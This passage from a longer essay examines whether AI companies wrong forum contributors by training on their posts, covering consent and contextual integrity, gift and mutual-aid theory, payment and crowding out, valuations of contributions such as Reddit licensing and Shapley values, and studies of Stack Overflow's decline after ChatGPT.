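A cheap chatbot helps everyone who uses it, whether or not they ever wrote an answer, and Ana pays the same subscription as anyone else. This isn't decisive against the fair-share claim, which never required a separate payment to each contributor. The claim does require something to go back to the shared resource, and a chatbot that saves Ana time doesn't help pay for the forum's servers or recruit its next moderator. A company that published its model for anyone to use and adapt would come closer to repaying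 in kind, though that wouldn't cover the forum's bills.

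## Consent, gifts and mutual aid

An AI company accused of exploiting Ana can reply that she gave her answers away. Nobody paid her, but she never asked for money, and she posted her answers where anyone could read them. The strength of this reply depends on what she agreed to and on why people on a forum help strangers.

### Four things called consent

When Ana joined the forum, she clicked to accept terms that let the owner use her posts and pass them on. This click counts for little morally. Diamantis points out in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* that consumers neither read nor understand such terms, partly because companies make them hard to read. In *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum (2011) found a deeper flaw, which is that even careful readers can't understand every fact that matters to their choice when they make it.

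Ana's share-alike licence is better evidence of consent, since it allows reuse for any purpose, including commercial use. But the licence deals only with copyright. A photographer who releases a portrait under an open licence has not agreed on the sitter's behalf to its use in an advertisement. Similarly, Ana can allow copying and still object to its effect on her forum.

She also posted in public, which invites people to read her answers and learn from them, but that doesn't mean she permitted every use. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), which examines a very large scraped dataset, makes this point about personal data, noting that under European law a new use has to be compatible with the context in which someone first collected the data. The Organization for Transformative Works' *AI and Data Scraping on the Archive* warned users of its fan-fiction site, Archive of Our Own (AO3),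 that people can use anything public for purposes its author never intended. That is true, but users who post knowing this haven't thereby agreed to those uses.

Finally, a contributor might agree to training. *FicSim* (2025), which presents a dataset for comparing long stories, gives an example of a real request. AO3 already allowed academics to collect information about its stories, but the researchers still wrote to each author, explained the project, answered questions and let authors withdraw at any time. Ana received no such request. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual practice as opt-in by default, since developers treat silence as a yes and leave authors to object. By the time an author objects, the company may already have trained the model.

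### Uses nobody foresaw

People can consent to things they haven't foreseen. Someone who gives a coat to a charity shop doesn't need to know who will wear it, and someone who leaves their body to science accepts experiments nobody has invented yet. They choose a broad purpose and leave the details to others. The company can argue that Ana did the same when she allowed reuse for any purpose.

But broad permissions rest on unstated assumptions. If you tell a neighbour to use your garden whenever he likes, he may bring friends you have never met, but he can't open a beer garden there, even though you never thought to rule it out. A sensible test is whether the new use serves or defeats the purpose for which you gave permission. Ana wanted to help programmers, so training serves her purpose so far as the chatbot helps them, but defeats it so far as it draws people away from the place where she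 helps them.

The consent claim also varies from person to person. Some contributors would have agreed to training and others would have refused, and a company that never asked can't assume that all of them would have agreed. Those who would have refused can do little about their older posts. In December 2022, the Organization for Transformative Works asked Common Crawl to stop scraping AO3, but it could not remove stories from the copies already in circulation. Contributors who have kept posting knowing this have a weaker complaint.

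### What the setting allows

Nissenbaum's own theory, contextual integrity, is a way to judge uses of information without relying on what people clicked. Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, proposed that people should gather and pass on information in ways that fit the norms of the setting it came from. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, says that a full description of an information flow includes the sender, the recipient, the person it is about, the kind of information, and the condition on which it passes, such as confidence, consent or reciprocity. Street cameras, for example, lack reciprocity, because people on the street can see a passer-by but not whoever is watching the camera. Defenders of the cameras leave out this difference when they say that any passer-by could see the same people.

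A practice that breaks the setting's norms is suspect but not automatically wrong. Its defenders can justify it by showing that it serves the people affected, wider moral and political values, and the purposes of the setting better than the old practice did. The theory is about personal information, so it applies directly to a patient's story and only by analogy to code or fiction.

Ana's programming answer about the database tool is about software, not about her. It is meant for any programmer who needs it, on condition that those who reuse it credit her and share alike. Training breaks the credit condition if the chatbot never mentions her. It also changes how the answer is used. Nissenbaum's five features don't cover use, although she has become increasingly persuaded that the theory needs a sixth that does. But the setting exists to get working code to people who are stuck, and a chatbot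 does that quickly. Nissenbaum's test could easily come out in the company's favour, unless the chatbot also leads people to stop posting new answers.

Suppose a man with lymphoma writes in an online support group that his treatment is making him sick and that he hasn't told his wife how frightened he is. He is writing to people with the same disease, who often tell him about themselves in return. A company that scrapes his post tells him nothing. The post may also reveal things about his wife that she never agreed to share. The group also suffers if members start to hold back, much as patients who fear leaks may lie to their doctors. Nissenbaum allows health information to be shared without the patient's agreement when this protects other people, so a company could argue that a model trained on such posts would help patients who never find the group. It would need good evidence, because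 it could probably train a useful medical model on less intimate text.

Researchers don't always ask such people for consent either. *Follow the Rules (or Not)* (2026), which examines how AI-generated replies fit the norms of online health communities, used members' posts without their informed consent, on the ground that this was not human subjects research. That may be correct under the research rules, but it doesn't show what the members expected. Their complaint, like complaints about the use of personal details posted on Facebook, has little to do with labour.

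Fan fiction uses characters and settings from existing books, films and shows. *Fanfiction in the Age of AI* (2025) describes its communities as global networks of non-profit writers and readers. In 2025 a user of the AI platform Hugging Face released a dataset of these stories. *Dataset Card for Archive of Our Own (AO3)*, by nyuuzyou, says it held about 12.6 million publicly accessible works with their authors' names and tags, and that the platform disabled access after a copyright takedown notice. Fan writers can't easily argue that all borrowing needs permission, since they borrow characters themselves, but they can say that they don't charge for the result. Allard School of Law's *AO3 vs AI* traces much of the anger about scraping to the fact that fan fiction is non-commercial. So selling a model trained on fan fiction breaks a norm more clearly than selling one trained on Ana's answers,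 which she released for commercial use.

*What's Privacy Good for?* (2025) objects that contextual integrity is built on existing norms, so it can't condemn a practice once it has become normal. Scraping for AI is well on the way to becoming normal. Nissenbaum's answer is that existing norms are only a starting point and have to pass the same moral evaluation as new ones. Diamantis doubts that this would help anyone in court, because so much depends on which familiar setting is compared with the new one. An AI company would compare its crawler to a reader in a public library, and the lymphoma patient would compare it to a stranger with a tape recorder at a group meeting. Diamantis expects the side with more money for lawyers to win that argument. This is a good reason not to turn the theory into law as it stands, but it can still help an honest person see what has changed.

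### How help comes back

Forum members help whoever needs it, and what they get in return usually comes from the group rather than from the person they helped. For example, a member named Ana answers a stranger's question about a fault. The stranger may never help her, but he thanks her, and other members see that she knows the subject. A student who finds the answer a year later learns enough to start answering beginners' questions. When Ana gets stuck on something else, somebody she has never helped explains it to her.

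The French anthropologist Marcel Mauss argued in *The Gift* (1925) that gifts in many societies look voluntary but carry duties to give, to accept and to give something back. These exchanges kept people tied to one another, whereas a buyer owes nothing more after paying. By that standard, an AI company that trains on forum posts has accepted a gift and ignored the duty that came with it. But Mauss was mostly describing gifts between clans and chiefs who knew exactly who had given what, and most forum readers give nothing back without anyone minding.

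The Russian anarchist Peter Kropotkin describes something closer to the forum in *Mutual Aid* (1902), which argues that cooperation helps animals and human groups survive. His examples include British lifeboat crews, volunteers who risked their lives for strangers without expecting the people they rescued to do the same for them. Yochai Benkler, a law professor who studied free software and Wikipedia in the 2000s, explained how this kind of cooperation can work on a large scale without wages or managers. Volunteers choose small tasks that suit them, and free-riders do little damage because reading a text doesn't use it up. A project can have a million readers who never contribute, as long as enough new people do.

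Chatbots threaten that condition. Suppose 100,000 people visit Ana's forum each month, one visitor in 10,000 becomes a regular helper, and 2% of the helpers leave each month. Ten people join each month, so the number of helpers settles at 500, where ten also leave. If chatbots take away 60% of the visitors, only four people join each month and the forum shrinks towards 200 helpers. If questions also fall by 60%, each helper is as busy as before and easy questions still get answers. But obscure questions are less likely to be answered, because there is less chance that one of 200 helpers has seen the fault before.

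When Ana answers questions on a forum, other members may give her thanks, respect, company and help with her own questions. Someone who gets her answer through a chatbot doesn't know she exists, so Ana gets no thanks and her standing doesn't grow. That person also never sees the forum, so they can't go on to help others there. But Ana can ask the chatbot her own questions, so the members' help may be easier to replace than their company or respect.

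As with image generators, a chatbot trained only on licensed material would harm the forum just as much if it were equally good. So asking Ana's permission would not protect the forum, but sending the chatbot's users to her answers might.

On fan fiction sites, writers receive comments in return for their stories. Columbia News Service's *Fanfiction Authors Say AI Comments Undermine Vital Reader–Writer Connections* (2025) describes a fan writer, Rose Ding, who posted a story for her favourite character's birthday after a year away and refreshed the page repeatedly, waiting for the first comment. A chatbot that produces stories on demand could take away the readers who comment on work like hers, and AI-generated comments mean she can no longer be sure that anyone has read the story.

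Support groups may be harder to replace. In *Catch the Patient, Not the AI*, Feng He (2026) studied House086, China's largest online community for lymphoma patients and their carers. Members used AI mostly for information, and roughly one in six described feeling overwhelmed by its output. When someone posted about an AI's advice, the others often responded to the medical or emotional problem behind the post and ignored the AI. Feng He concludes that AI does not replace the community's work of making sense of an illness. That is plausible, but the posts come from people who still use the forum, and patients satisfied with a chatbot may never have posted.

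### The case for giving to everyone

The writer Molly White makes the strongest case against the consent claim, although she shares much of the contributors' anger. *Wait, not like that*, her essay on open access and AI, describes people who gave their work away and then discover a use they hate. A Wikipedia editor finds a carefully researched article in an e-book for sale on Amazon, or a photographer finds a freely licensed wildlife picture in a collection of crypto tokens. White finds their anger understandable but thinks acting on it would destroy what they set out to build.

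Free knowledge is valuable because people can use it without asking permission. A teacher can translate an article, and a start-up can build a reading tool for blind people, without getting consent from 200 editors. A licence cannot allow this freedom and also rule out every use that some contributor might dislike. If each new use needed consent, only people with time and lawyers could negotiate it, and text by authors who had died or disappeared could not be used. Tighter licences may not stop AI companies, which have already trained on fully copyrighted work.

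White also objects that barriers usually keep out people they weren't meant to stop. A paywall shuts out readers without money, and a puzzle meant to block bots can block disabled people. Barriers can also hide a page from search engines, so people who would have been welcome never find it. If a child learns from ChatGPT that carbon dioxide traps heat, thanks to a volunteer's work on Wikipedia, the volunteer has achieved what they wanted. White asks whether it matters that the child never visited the site.

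This argument is very persuasive about Wikipedia and fairly persuasive about Ana, who chose a licence that lets companies use her work. A lifeboat crew rescues sailors without asking who owns the ship. The argument is much weaker for the lymphoma patient, who was talking to fellow patients and never offered his fears as free knowledge. It also doesn't justify crawling a site that has instructed crawlers to stay out. *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use* (Macpherson and Tumadóttir, 2026) cites a report that 30% of web scrapes violate such instructions.

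White still wants AI companies to pay for heavy use of infrastructure and to credit their sources. The companies load Wikipedia's servers with automated traffic, and when they don't say where an answer came from, readers have no reason to visit the site, where they might become editors or donate. White calls this relationship "vampiric". Macpherson and Tumadóttir, who work for two organisations that campaign for open access, similarly worry about companies that restrict access to shared knowledge and about rights holders who respond by restricting access to their own. So someone can reject the consent claim almost entirely and still think the companies should help to maintain what they use.

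### Whether payment weakens the motive to give

If companies do owe contributors something, they could pay them, but a long line of research asks whether payment can make people less willing to give. It began with the British social researcher Richard Titmuss, whose book *The Gift Relationship* (1970) compared Britain's unpaid blood donors with the American system, which depended mostly on paid ones. Titmuss argued that payment gave sick people a reason to hide their illnesses, wasted blood and money, and took away a chance to act out of regard for others.

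Niza, Tung and Marteau (2013) point out in *Incentivizing Blood Donation* that Titmuss did not predict that paid donors would give less blood, although many people believe he did. Economists and psychologists developed that idea later and called it crowding out. One explanation is that people lose interest in a task when a reward makes them feel controlled. Another is that donors like to be seen as generous, and payment makes it hard for anyone to tell whether they gave for the money.

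*Crowding Out in Blood Donation* (Mellström and Johannesson, 2008) reports what Mellström and Johannesson describe as the first experimental test with blood donors. They randomly divided 262 Swedish students who were not yet donors into three groups and invited them to take the health examination that new donors must pass. They offered one group no reward, another 50 kronor (about $7), and theathird a choice between keeping the 50 kronor and giving it to a children's cancer charity. Overall, 43% agreed without payment, 33% with payment and 44% with the charity option, but differences of this size could easily be due to chance. Among women, the share fell from 52% to 30% with payment and went back up to 53% with the charity option, and both changes were statistically significant. Men barely responded to either offer.

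The result for women became well known, but it is weak evidence because the researchers hadn't planned to compare men and women, and the groups were small. Niza and colleagues later reviewed seven randomised studies with 93,328 participants and reported that larger studies had not replicated the difference. They could pool five of the studies, and found that incentives multiplied the odds of donating by about 1.22, with a plausible range from 0.91 to 1.63. Since 1 would mean no effect, they found no sign that rewards reduce donations. They concluded that rewards are a waste of money, but this goes too far because the range also includes a large increase in donations.

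Other field studies also count against crowding out. In *Blood Donations and Incentives*, Goette and Stutzer offered lottery tickets in an experiment with more than 10,000 previous donors. Donations rose, especially among less motivated donors, and did not fall after the experiment ended. *The Effects of Information, Social and Economic Incentives*, a study in Argentina by Iajya, Lacetera and colleagues, found that only the more valuable rewards brought in extra donations. *The Introduction of Paid Plasma in Canada and the U.S* reports that unpaid blood donations rose slightly when companies began paying for plasma nearby.

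Small payments may do more harm when people are raising money for a cause. *Comparing the effects of non-monetary incentives and monetary incentives* (2024) reports a field experiment in which students who got low pay collected less for charity than students who got nothing, while non-monetary rewards raised the total. But the economist Irsova and co-authors combined many experiments on pay and performance and found that the average effect in field experiments was zero or tiny after correcting for journals' tendency to publish striking results. That correction weakens the case that payment either helps or hurts.

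The closest evidence to Ana's situation comes from online work. *Knowledge Market Design* reports an experiment in which researchers posted real library questions at different prices on Google Answers, a site where users paid for research. Higher prices led to longer answers but not better ones, while people with better reputations gave better answers. *Motivation and Contribution in Open Source Software* (2026) cites an earlier study in which pay did not undermine the motivation of developers on Apache, a widely used web server. However, Ana is more likely to be offered a few cents for a forum answer, which is very different from a salary that lets a programmer work on a favourite project.

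### What payment can and can't repair

The experiments give little reason to fear that money would destroy Ana's wish to help, and payment for her old answers would come too late to affect why she wrote them. If payment deepens the objection, it must be because of what payment means to people. Benkler gave the example of a dinner guest who takes out a chequebook at the end of the evening instead of bringing wine. The host gains the price of the meal but will probably never invite that guest again. A company that sent the lymphoma patient five dollars for his post would insult him in the same way, even if the money had no effect on how often he posted.

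Paying someone afterwards also doesn't mean they consented. If Ana would have refused, a cheque compensates her for her work being used without her permission, but the company still made the decision for her. If she would have agreed for a price, the cheque may settle her complaint, and she needn't be ashamed of accepting it, because people who give freely to one another are entitled to charge a business.

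Paying individual members of a forum would do less for the group than for those members. It would not bring back the visitors who used to become helpers, and it would reward people who wrote popular answers but leave out the moderators who deleted spam. Members might also argue about who deserves credit for an answer that five of them improved. Money for the forum's servers and moderation would fit mutual aid much better, because it would return to the group as other help does. Even then, a well-funded forum with no newcomers would eventually run out of people to answer questions, so the AI company would also have to send some of its users there.

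## Measurements of what unpaid contributions are worth

Researchers and companies have estimated what contributions like Ana's are worth in three main ways. Replacement cost is what it would cost to pay people to reproduce the material, which is about $6,000 for Ana's 400 answers. Market price is what buyers have paid for similar material, which puts her answers at about $5. Marginal value is how much worse a model would be without a particular contribution, and for her answers it is almost nothing.

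### The cost of writing the training data again

*The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) estimates the replacement cost of the text used to train 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. It assumes that a writer produces 30 words a minute, which leaves almost no time for thinking, and earns $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. At those rates, a million words cost about $2,140, and ten trillion words, roughly the size of a large recent training set, cost about $21 billion. The paper compares its results with earlier estimates of each model's training cost, which cover hardware, electricity and sometimes salaries.

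For every model Kandpal and Raffel studied, paying the people who wrote the training text would have cost at least ten times as much as the training, and usually no more than 1,000 times as much. The ratio was about 300 for OpenAI's GPT-4 and about 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3. Kandpal and Raffel conclude that this payment should be the largest expense in building a language model.

The paper assumes a low wage and a fast writing speed to avoid accusations of exaggeration. Its method values the 40 million words of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at $85,560, whereas the fifteenth edition cost $32 million before printing, nearly 400 times as much. The paper also calculates that it would itself have taken two hours to write, but a footnote adds that it took considerably longer.

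Other assumptions raise the estimate. Kandpal and Raffel define replacement cost as the price of an equally useful dataset, but they calculate the price of an equally long one. A company that had to pay by the word would buy far fewer words. It wouldn't commission advertising copy or many summaries of the same film, and it could train on the same text more than once. Kandpal and Raffel cite a 2023 finding that a model can train on the same text four times with little loss of quality, which suggests that a company could cut the bill by up to three quarters. Paid staff also wrote much of the web, including most of its journalism and marketing, so part of the bill is for work that somebody has already paid for.

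The ratio between the two costs is less informative than the costs themselves. DeepSeek-V3 has such a high ratio partly because its developer trained it unusually cheaply. If a company halves its computing bill, the ratio doubles, even if the amount of writing in the training data stays the same.

Kandpal and Raffel also compared the cost of the text with the annual revenue of ten organisations that train large models. The cost was more than a tenth of revenue for eight of them and more than total revenue for three. But these organisations trained on many of the same web pages, which people only had to write once. If all ten paid the full replacement cost, the writers would receive about ten times what the work was worth at the assumed wage, so each organisation would owe much less if they shared the cost.

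### The cost of paying Reddit's moderators

In *Measuring the Monetary Value of Online Volunteer Work*, Li, Hecht and Chancellor (2022) measured the time Reddit moderators spend on their work, because moderators produce little text and a price per word would miss most of what they do. Reddit keeps private logs of moderators' actions, such as removing a comment or banning a user. The researchers obtained logs from 126 communities, covering more than 800,000 actions by over 900 people. They estimated how long each action took from the time between actions, and treated a gap of more than a minute as a break. They then used a statistical model to extend the result to all of Reddit's roughly 21,500 active moderators.

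"Measuring the Monetary Value of Online Volunteer Work" (2022) estimates that Reddit's volunteer moderators worked at least 466 hours a day in 2020. At the median rate of $20 an hour that American freelancers charged for moderating content, this work was worth $3.4 million a year, or 2.8% of Reddit's 2019 revenue. At the median rate in the Philippines, where social media companies employ many moderators, it was worth $1 million.

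These sums are surprisingly small for work that Reddit could hardly do without. The average active moderator works about 78 seconds a day, which is worth about $158 a year. But the busiest tenth of the moderators in the logs did 68% of the work. Someone who moderated for 40 minutes every day, the top of the range for that group, would earn about $4,900 a year at the American rate.

The logs leave out a lot of work, including replying to users' messages, arguing with other moderators about difficult cases, and programming tools that remove spam automatically. Li and colleagues therefore call their figure a minimum, and *The Gray Area* (2026), a paper on disagreements between moderators, still cites it as one. The figure is also out of date, because Reddit had 52 million daily users at the time of the study and has about 130 million today. If moderators' hours grew in proportion, their work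 would be worth about $8.5 million a year, or 0.4% of Reddit's 2025 revenue.

Work can be important even if it would cost little to replace. A restaurant may spend little on washing up, but it would have to close if nobody did it. Li and colleagues didn't try to estimate how much advertising revenue moderators protect by keeping Reddit usable, and they note that doing so might require a sophisticated experiment, if it is possible at all.

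### What AI companies have paid for forum posts

Reddit is a useful source of market prices because it must report its earnings to shareholders. In the draft prospectus for its 2024 stock market flotation, Reddit said its archive of over one billion posts and 16 billion comments was a foundational part of how companies had trained many leading language models. Fortune (2024) reported that Reddit had signed licensing contracts that January worth $203 million over two to three years, and expected at least $66.4 million from them in 2024. One licence, with Google, was worth $60 million a year, according to a Reuters report that 404 Media cited. Reddit announced an agreement with OpenAI a few months later without giving a price. The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026) puts the Google and OpenAI deals together at hundreds of millions of dollars.

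Reddit reports this income as "other revenue". PPC Land explains that this category also includes premium subscriptions, so it overstates what AI companies pay. The annual figures below come from the revenue note in Reddit's 2025 annual report (2026), and those for the latest quarter come from *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall* (Rijo, 2026).

| Period | Other revenue | Total revenue | Share of total |
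|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $15 million | $804 million | 1.9% |
| 2024 | $115 million | $1,300 million | 8.8% |
| 2025 | $140 million | $2,203 million | 6.4% |
| July to September 2026 | $48 million | $895 million | 5.4% |

Reddit's other revenue was 35% higher in the latest quarter than a year earlier, but its advertising revenue grew faster. At the end of 2025, Reddit was still due $143.7 million under long-term contracts, mostly content licences. It expected to earn $118.9 million of that in 2026 and $24.8 million in 2027, which suggests that the original deals are running out. Investors had hoped for replacements, and Reddit's shares fell 21% on 31 July 2026 after it announced none.

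All of these licence fees go to Reddit, and none to the people who wrote the posts or to the moderators. Reddit says in its draft prospectus that it "is really built by our users" and mentions plans to let some contributors earn money from the company and from other members, but it doesn't link those payments to licensing. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general problem, in which intermediaries license creators' work without asking them.

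The price also covers a continuous supply of new posts, which a chatbot can look up when a user asks about something recent. A buyer may also be paying to avoid a lawsuit like the one Reddit brought against Anthropic. But a company that already has copies of the archive, or expects a court to treat training as fair use, has less reason to pay. The $203 million reflects all of these considerations, so it isn't a clean measure of how useful the posts are for training.

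According to The Straits Times, Reddit's chief operating officer, Jen Wong, told Bloomberg that besides money, the company now wants AI products to bring it new users. In July 2026, Qué!'s *Reddit se replantea su acuerdo millonario con Google* reported that Reddit was debating whether to renew the Google licence, because AI answers in search results were taking away its visitors. Losing about 6% of its advertising revenue would cost Reddit as much as it earned from everything else in the latest quarter. A 6% fall in visitors would probably cost it less than that, because visitors from search engines are worth less to advertisers than regular users.

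### How much one answer changes a model

Data attribution is the study of how particular pieces of training data affect what a model does. In the most direct method, a removal test, researchers train one model on all the data and another on everything except one of Ana's answers, then compare the two. They might measure how much less probability the second model assigns to a correct solution to a programming problem.

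Nobody tests every item in a large dataset this way, because each test requires training a new model, which can cost millions of dollars. Researchers approximate the result instead. One technique uses calculus to estimate how the model's internal numbers would differ without the item. Another compares saved versions of the model from before and after it trained on the item. A much cheaper method searches for training text that resembles the model's output, but Kandpal and Raffel doubt that this is accurate enough to decide what people get paid.

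Even a perfect removal test can undervalue duplicate answers. Suppose Ana and another programmer, Ben, each post a fix for the same fault, and a model that can supply the fix is worth $100 more than one that can't. If the company removes Ana's answer, the model can still learn the fix from Ben's, so her answer scores zero. Ben's answer scores zero for the same reason, yet the company would lose the full $100 if it removed both.

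This explains how a forum can be indispensable even though nearly every individual answer on it is worth almost nothing. Other people have covered most of the same problems, and a model learns general habits of good coding from millions of examples at once. Similarly, removing one vote from an election almost never changes who wins.

The Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation, deals with the duplicates. It imagines the contributors joining one at a time and asks how much each adds on arrival. Because the answer depends on who came earlier, it takes the average over every possible order:

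> Shapley value of a contributor = the average, over all orders of joining, of (the value of the group just after the contributor joins − its value just before)

Ana adds $100 if she joins before Ben and nothing if she joins after him. Each order is equally likely, so her Shapley value is $50, and so is Ben's. Unlike the removal scores, the two values add up to the $100 that the fix is worth.

The calculation can't be done exactly at any realistic scale. A set of 30 answers has more than a billion possible groupings, and the exact method requires training a model on each one. Researchers therefore use samples and shortcuts. Wührl and colleagues call data attribution for language models "still largely unsolved", and point out that commercial developers don't disclose what they trained on.

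A Shapley value measures how useful a contribution is to the model, not the labour that went into it. If Ben had copied Ana's fix and posted it under his own name, he would still get half, because his copy is as useful as her original. If 98 other people copied it too, Ana would get only $1. A payment scheme based on Shapley values would need some other way to establish who did the work.

Removal scores and Shapley values can give very different sums. Suppose all the text a company trains on is worth $10 billion to it and consists of 20 billion equally useful items. Removing any one item might make no measurable difference, but the average Shapley value would be 50 cents, or $200 for Ana's 400 answers. Even $200 is too high, because a full calculation would credit a large part of the $10 billion to the computer chips and engineers the model also needed.

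Some of Ana's answers may be worth much more than the average. If she is the only person who has explained why a certain database tool loses data, removing her explanation could make the model fail whenever a customer has that fault, but would hardly affect its score on a general programming test. So the marginal value of her answer depends on whether someone measures it by the model's overall performance or by the few conversations in which it matters.

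### Four figures for the same 400 answers

Paying an equally skilled person to write Ana's answers again would cost $6,000, assuming half an hour per answer and $30 an hour, a modest rate for a programmer. At the rates Kandpal and Raffel used, the replacement cost would be only $170 if each answer is about 200 words long.

Reddit earned $203 million from its first contracts, or 1.2 cents for each of its 17 billion posts and comments. If Ana's forum earned the same market price per item, her 400 answers would bring in $4.80. An equal split is unfair to Ana, because many Reddit comments are one-line jokes. But even if her answers were worth a hundred times the average, her share would be $480, assuming the platform keeps nothing for itself.

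| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement cost, skilled wage | 400 answers × half an hour × $30 | $6,000 |
| Replacement cost, lowest plausible rates | 80,000 words at 30 words a minute and $3.85 an hour | About $170 |
| Market price | 400 equal shares of $203 million among 17 billion items | About $4.80 |
| Marginal value | The model's performance with her answers, minus its performance without them | Close to zero |

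None of these figures is enough to settle what the company owes Ana. Redoing her work would cost $6,000, but the company wouldn't have paid that much. If it couldn't have used her answers for free, it would have done without most of them, so using them saved it less than $6,000.

The $4.80 price depends on what the buyer could get without paying. If the Supreme Court ruled that training requires permission, the price of forum posts would probably rise sharply, even though Ana's work would be the same. The price also cannot be used to test the exploitation claim, because two companies agreed on it without the contributors.

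A marginal value near zero gives a company good reason not to negotiate with Ana individually. But dividing money by marginal value would pay nearly all contributors almost nothing. As with Wertheimer's fair price, the result depends on whether to value each answer separately or the archive as a whole, and no measurement can settle which to choose.

The consent and displacement claims don't depend on what the answers are worth. Someone making the fair-share claim would want to know what the forum's servers and moderation cost, but none of the four figures includes that.

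### Whether AI companies still need people's contributions

Contributors' bargaining power depends on whether AI companies will need more of their work. Companies can reduce that need mainly by training on synthetic data, which is text that other models have written, or by using reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes its successful attempts more likely.

Some synthetic data is rephrased human writing. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 language models on different mixtures of web pages and synthetic text. With large amounts of data, a mixture of one third rephrased web pages and two thirds ordinary ones reached the same performance five to ten times faster than ordinary pages alone. Rephrased pages alone were no faster than ordinary ones, and synthetic textbooks alone were worse in many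 subjects. Synthetic text therefore sped up training when added to human text, but did not replace it. A rephrased version of one of Ana's answers also depends on Ana having worked out the solution.

Reinforcement learning is a bigger departure from training on human-written examples. In January 2025 DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason by attempting maths and programming problems whose answers a computer could check. Its score on a difficult American school maths competition rose from about 16% to over 70%, without any human-written examples of reasoning. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Zhao and colleagues went further by having a model invent its own programming tasks and check its solutions by running the code. It did better than similar models trained on tens of thousands of problems that people had selected.

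Both of these models had already trained on enormous amounts of human text. R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3, whose training text Kandpal and Raffel priced at about 6,000 times the cost of its training. Reinforcement learning reduced the need for new human examples, but it relied on a model that people's writing had made possible. This matters for a claim about past work, because a company that needs no more answers from Ana has still benefited from the 400 she already wrote.

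The methods work best where a computer can check the result, and programming is one of the easiest subjects to check. A coding agent can now install a database tool, reproduce a fault and test a fix without reading a forum. Future answers like Ana's are therefore easier to do without than future posts by lymphoma patients, because running code can't show how a new treatment affects the people who take it.

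The licensing market offers mixed evidence from 2026. Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, told investors that data licensing was "an expanding marketplace" beyond Google and OpenAI, and the company's other revenue was still growing in the autumn. But Huffman had an interest in saying so, because Reddit sells licences, and the company had no new agreement to announce. Even a new agreement wouldn't necessarily mean that developers need posts for training, since they may mainly want chatbots to look up current discussions. Wührl and colleagues argue that the AI industry will depend on human creators in the long run and will suffer if those creators lose their reasons to contribute. For programming, at least, progress in reinforcement learning makes that less certain than it seemed a few years ago.

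## Studies of online communities after chatbots arrived

AI chatbots can reduce contributions to a programming forum in two ways. Programmers may take their questions to a chatbot instead, which leaves regular contributors with fewer to answer. Contributors may also stop posting because they resent a company training on their work. Only this resentment is a reaction to training, since programmers would switch to chatbots just as quickly if nobody on the forum knew how chatbots learn.

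Researchers can partly separate the effects of substitution and resentment. Substitution should reduce posting most on the subjects chatbots handle best. Resentment should be stronger among people who know that a company used their work than among similar people whose work it did not use.

### Stack Overflow in the first six months

Stack Overflow's users were writing about 60,000 questions and answers a week when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and about 40,000 a week six months later. ChatGPT can't have caused the whole drop, because weekly posts had already been falling by about 7,000 a year since 2016.

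*Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) estimated ChatGPT's effect on Stack Overflow by comparing the site with four forums whose users had less opportunity or less reason to switch to ChatGPT. Two were programming forums in Russian and Chinese, mostly serving countries where OpenAI didn't offer ChatGPT. The other two were mathematics forums, one for university students and one for researchers, and the free version of ChatGPT was then bad at mathematics. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that without ChatGPT all five forums would have grown or shrunk at about the same rate, so any extra decline on Stack Overflow is attributed to ChatGPT. The five had grown or shrunk at similar rates for most of 2022, which makes the assumption easier to accept.

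By the end of April 2023, activity on Stack Overflow was about 25% lower than expected from the comparison, with about 40,000 posts a week instead of 53,000. The average drop over the whole six months was smaller, at 15%, because people took time to adopt ChatGPT.

The researchers call 25% a lower bound. Some people in Russia and China reached ChatGPT anyway, so the comparison forums probably lost posts too, which would hide part of the effect. But other errors could make the estimate too high. For example, American technology companies laid off tens of thousands of people that winter, which may have reduced posting on an English-language forum more than on a Russian one. The estimate for questions alone was smaller, at about 10%, and was not statistically significant by the usual standard.

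The differences between programming languages are better evidence that people were using chatbots instead of posting. Posting fell most for widely used languages such as Python and JavaScript, which have the most public code for a model to learn from. Contributors boycotting the site out of resentment would have had no obvious reason to cut back more on popular languages than on obscure ones. The data also end in May 2023, a year before Stack Overflow's agreement with OpenAI led to protests.

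### Why Reddit's programmers kept posting

Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, measured visits to Stack Overflow as well as posts. They used a weighted mix of other large websites, whose traffic had closely matched Stack Overflow's before ChatGPT, to predict how many visits it would have had without ChatGPT. Actual visits were about a million a day, or 12%, below the prediction. The number of questions on the site's 50 most popular topics also fell markedly compared with the same months a year earlier.

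The researchers then made the same year-on-year comparison for Reddit boards on the same topics and found no detectable decline. They attribute the difference to "social fabric". Stack Overflow focuses on exchanging information, while members of Reddit's programming boards have stronger social bonds, for which a chatbot is a poor substitute.

This is plausible, and fits the idea that a forum's help is easier to replace than its companionship. But Burtch and colleagues didn't measure friendships. People also go to Reddit for news, career advice and arguments about which language to learn, and the chatbots of early 2023 may have been worse at those than at fixing code. If so, Reddit would become less protected as chatbots improved. The data stop in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT's release, and Burtch and colleagues warn that the long-run effects could be different.

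### Stack Overflow since 2023

Those early losses turned out to be the start of a much larger collapse. KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026), an article on a German AI site, gives these counts from Stack Overflow's public database:

| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014, the peak | 207,169 |
| November 2022 | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
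| June 2026 | 1,705 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

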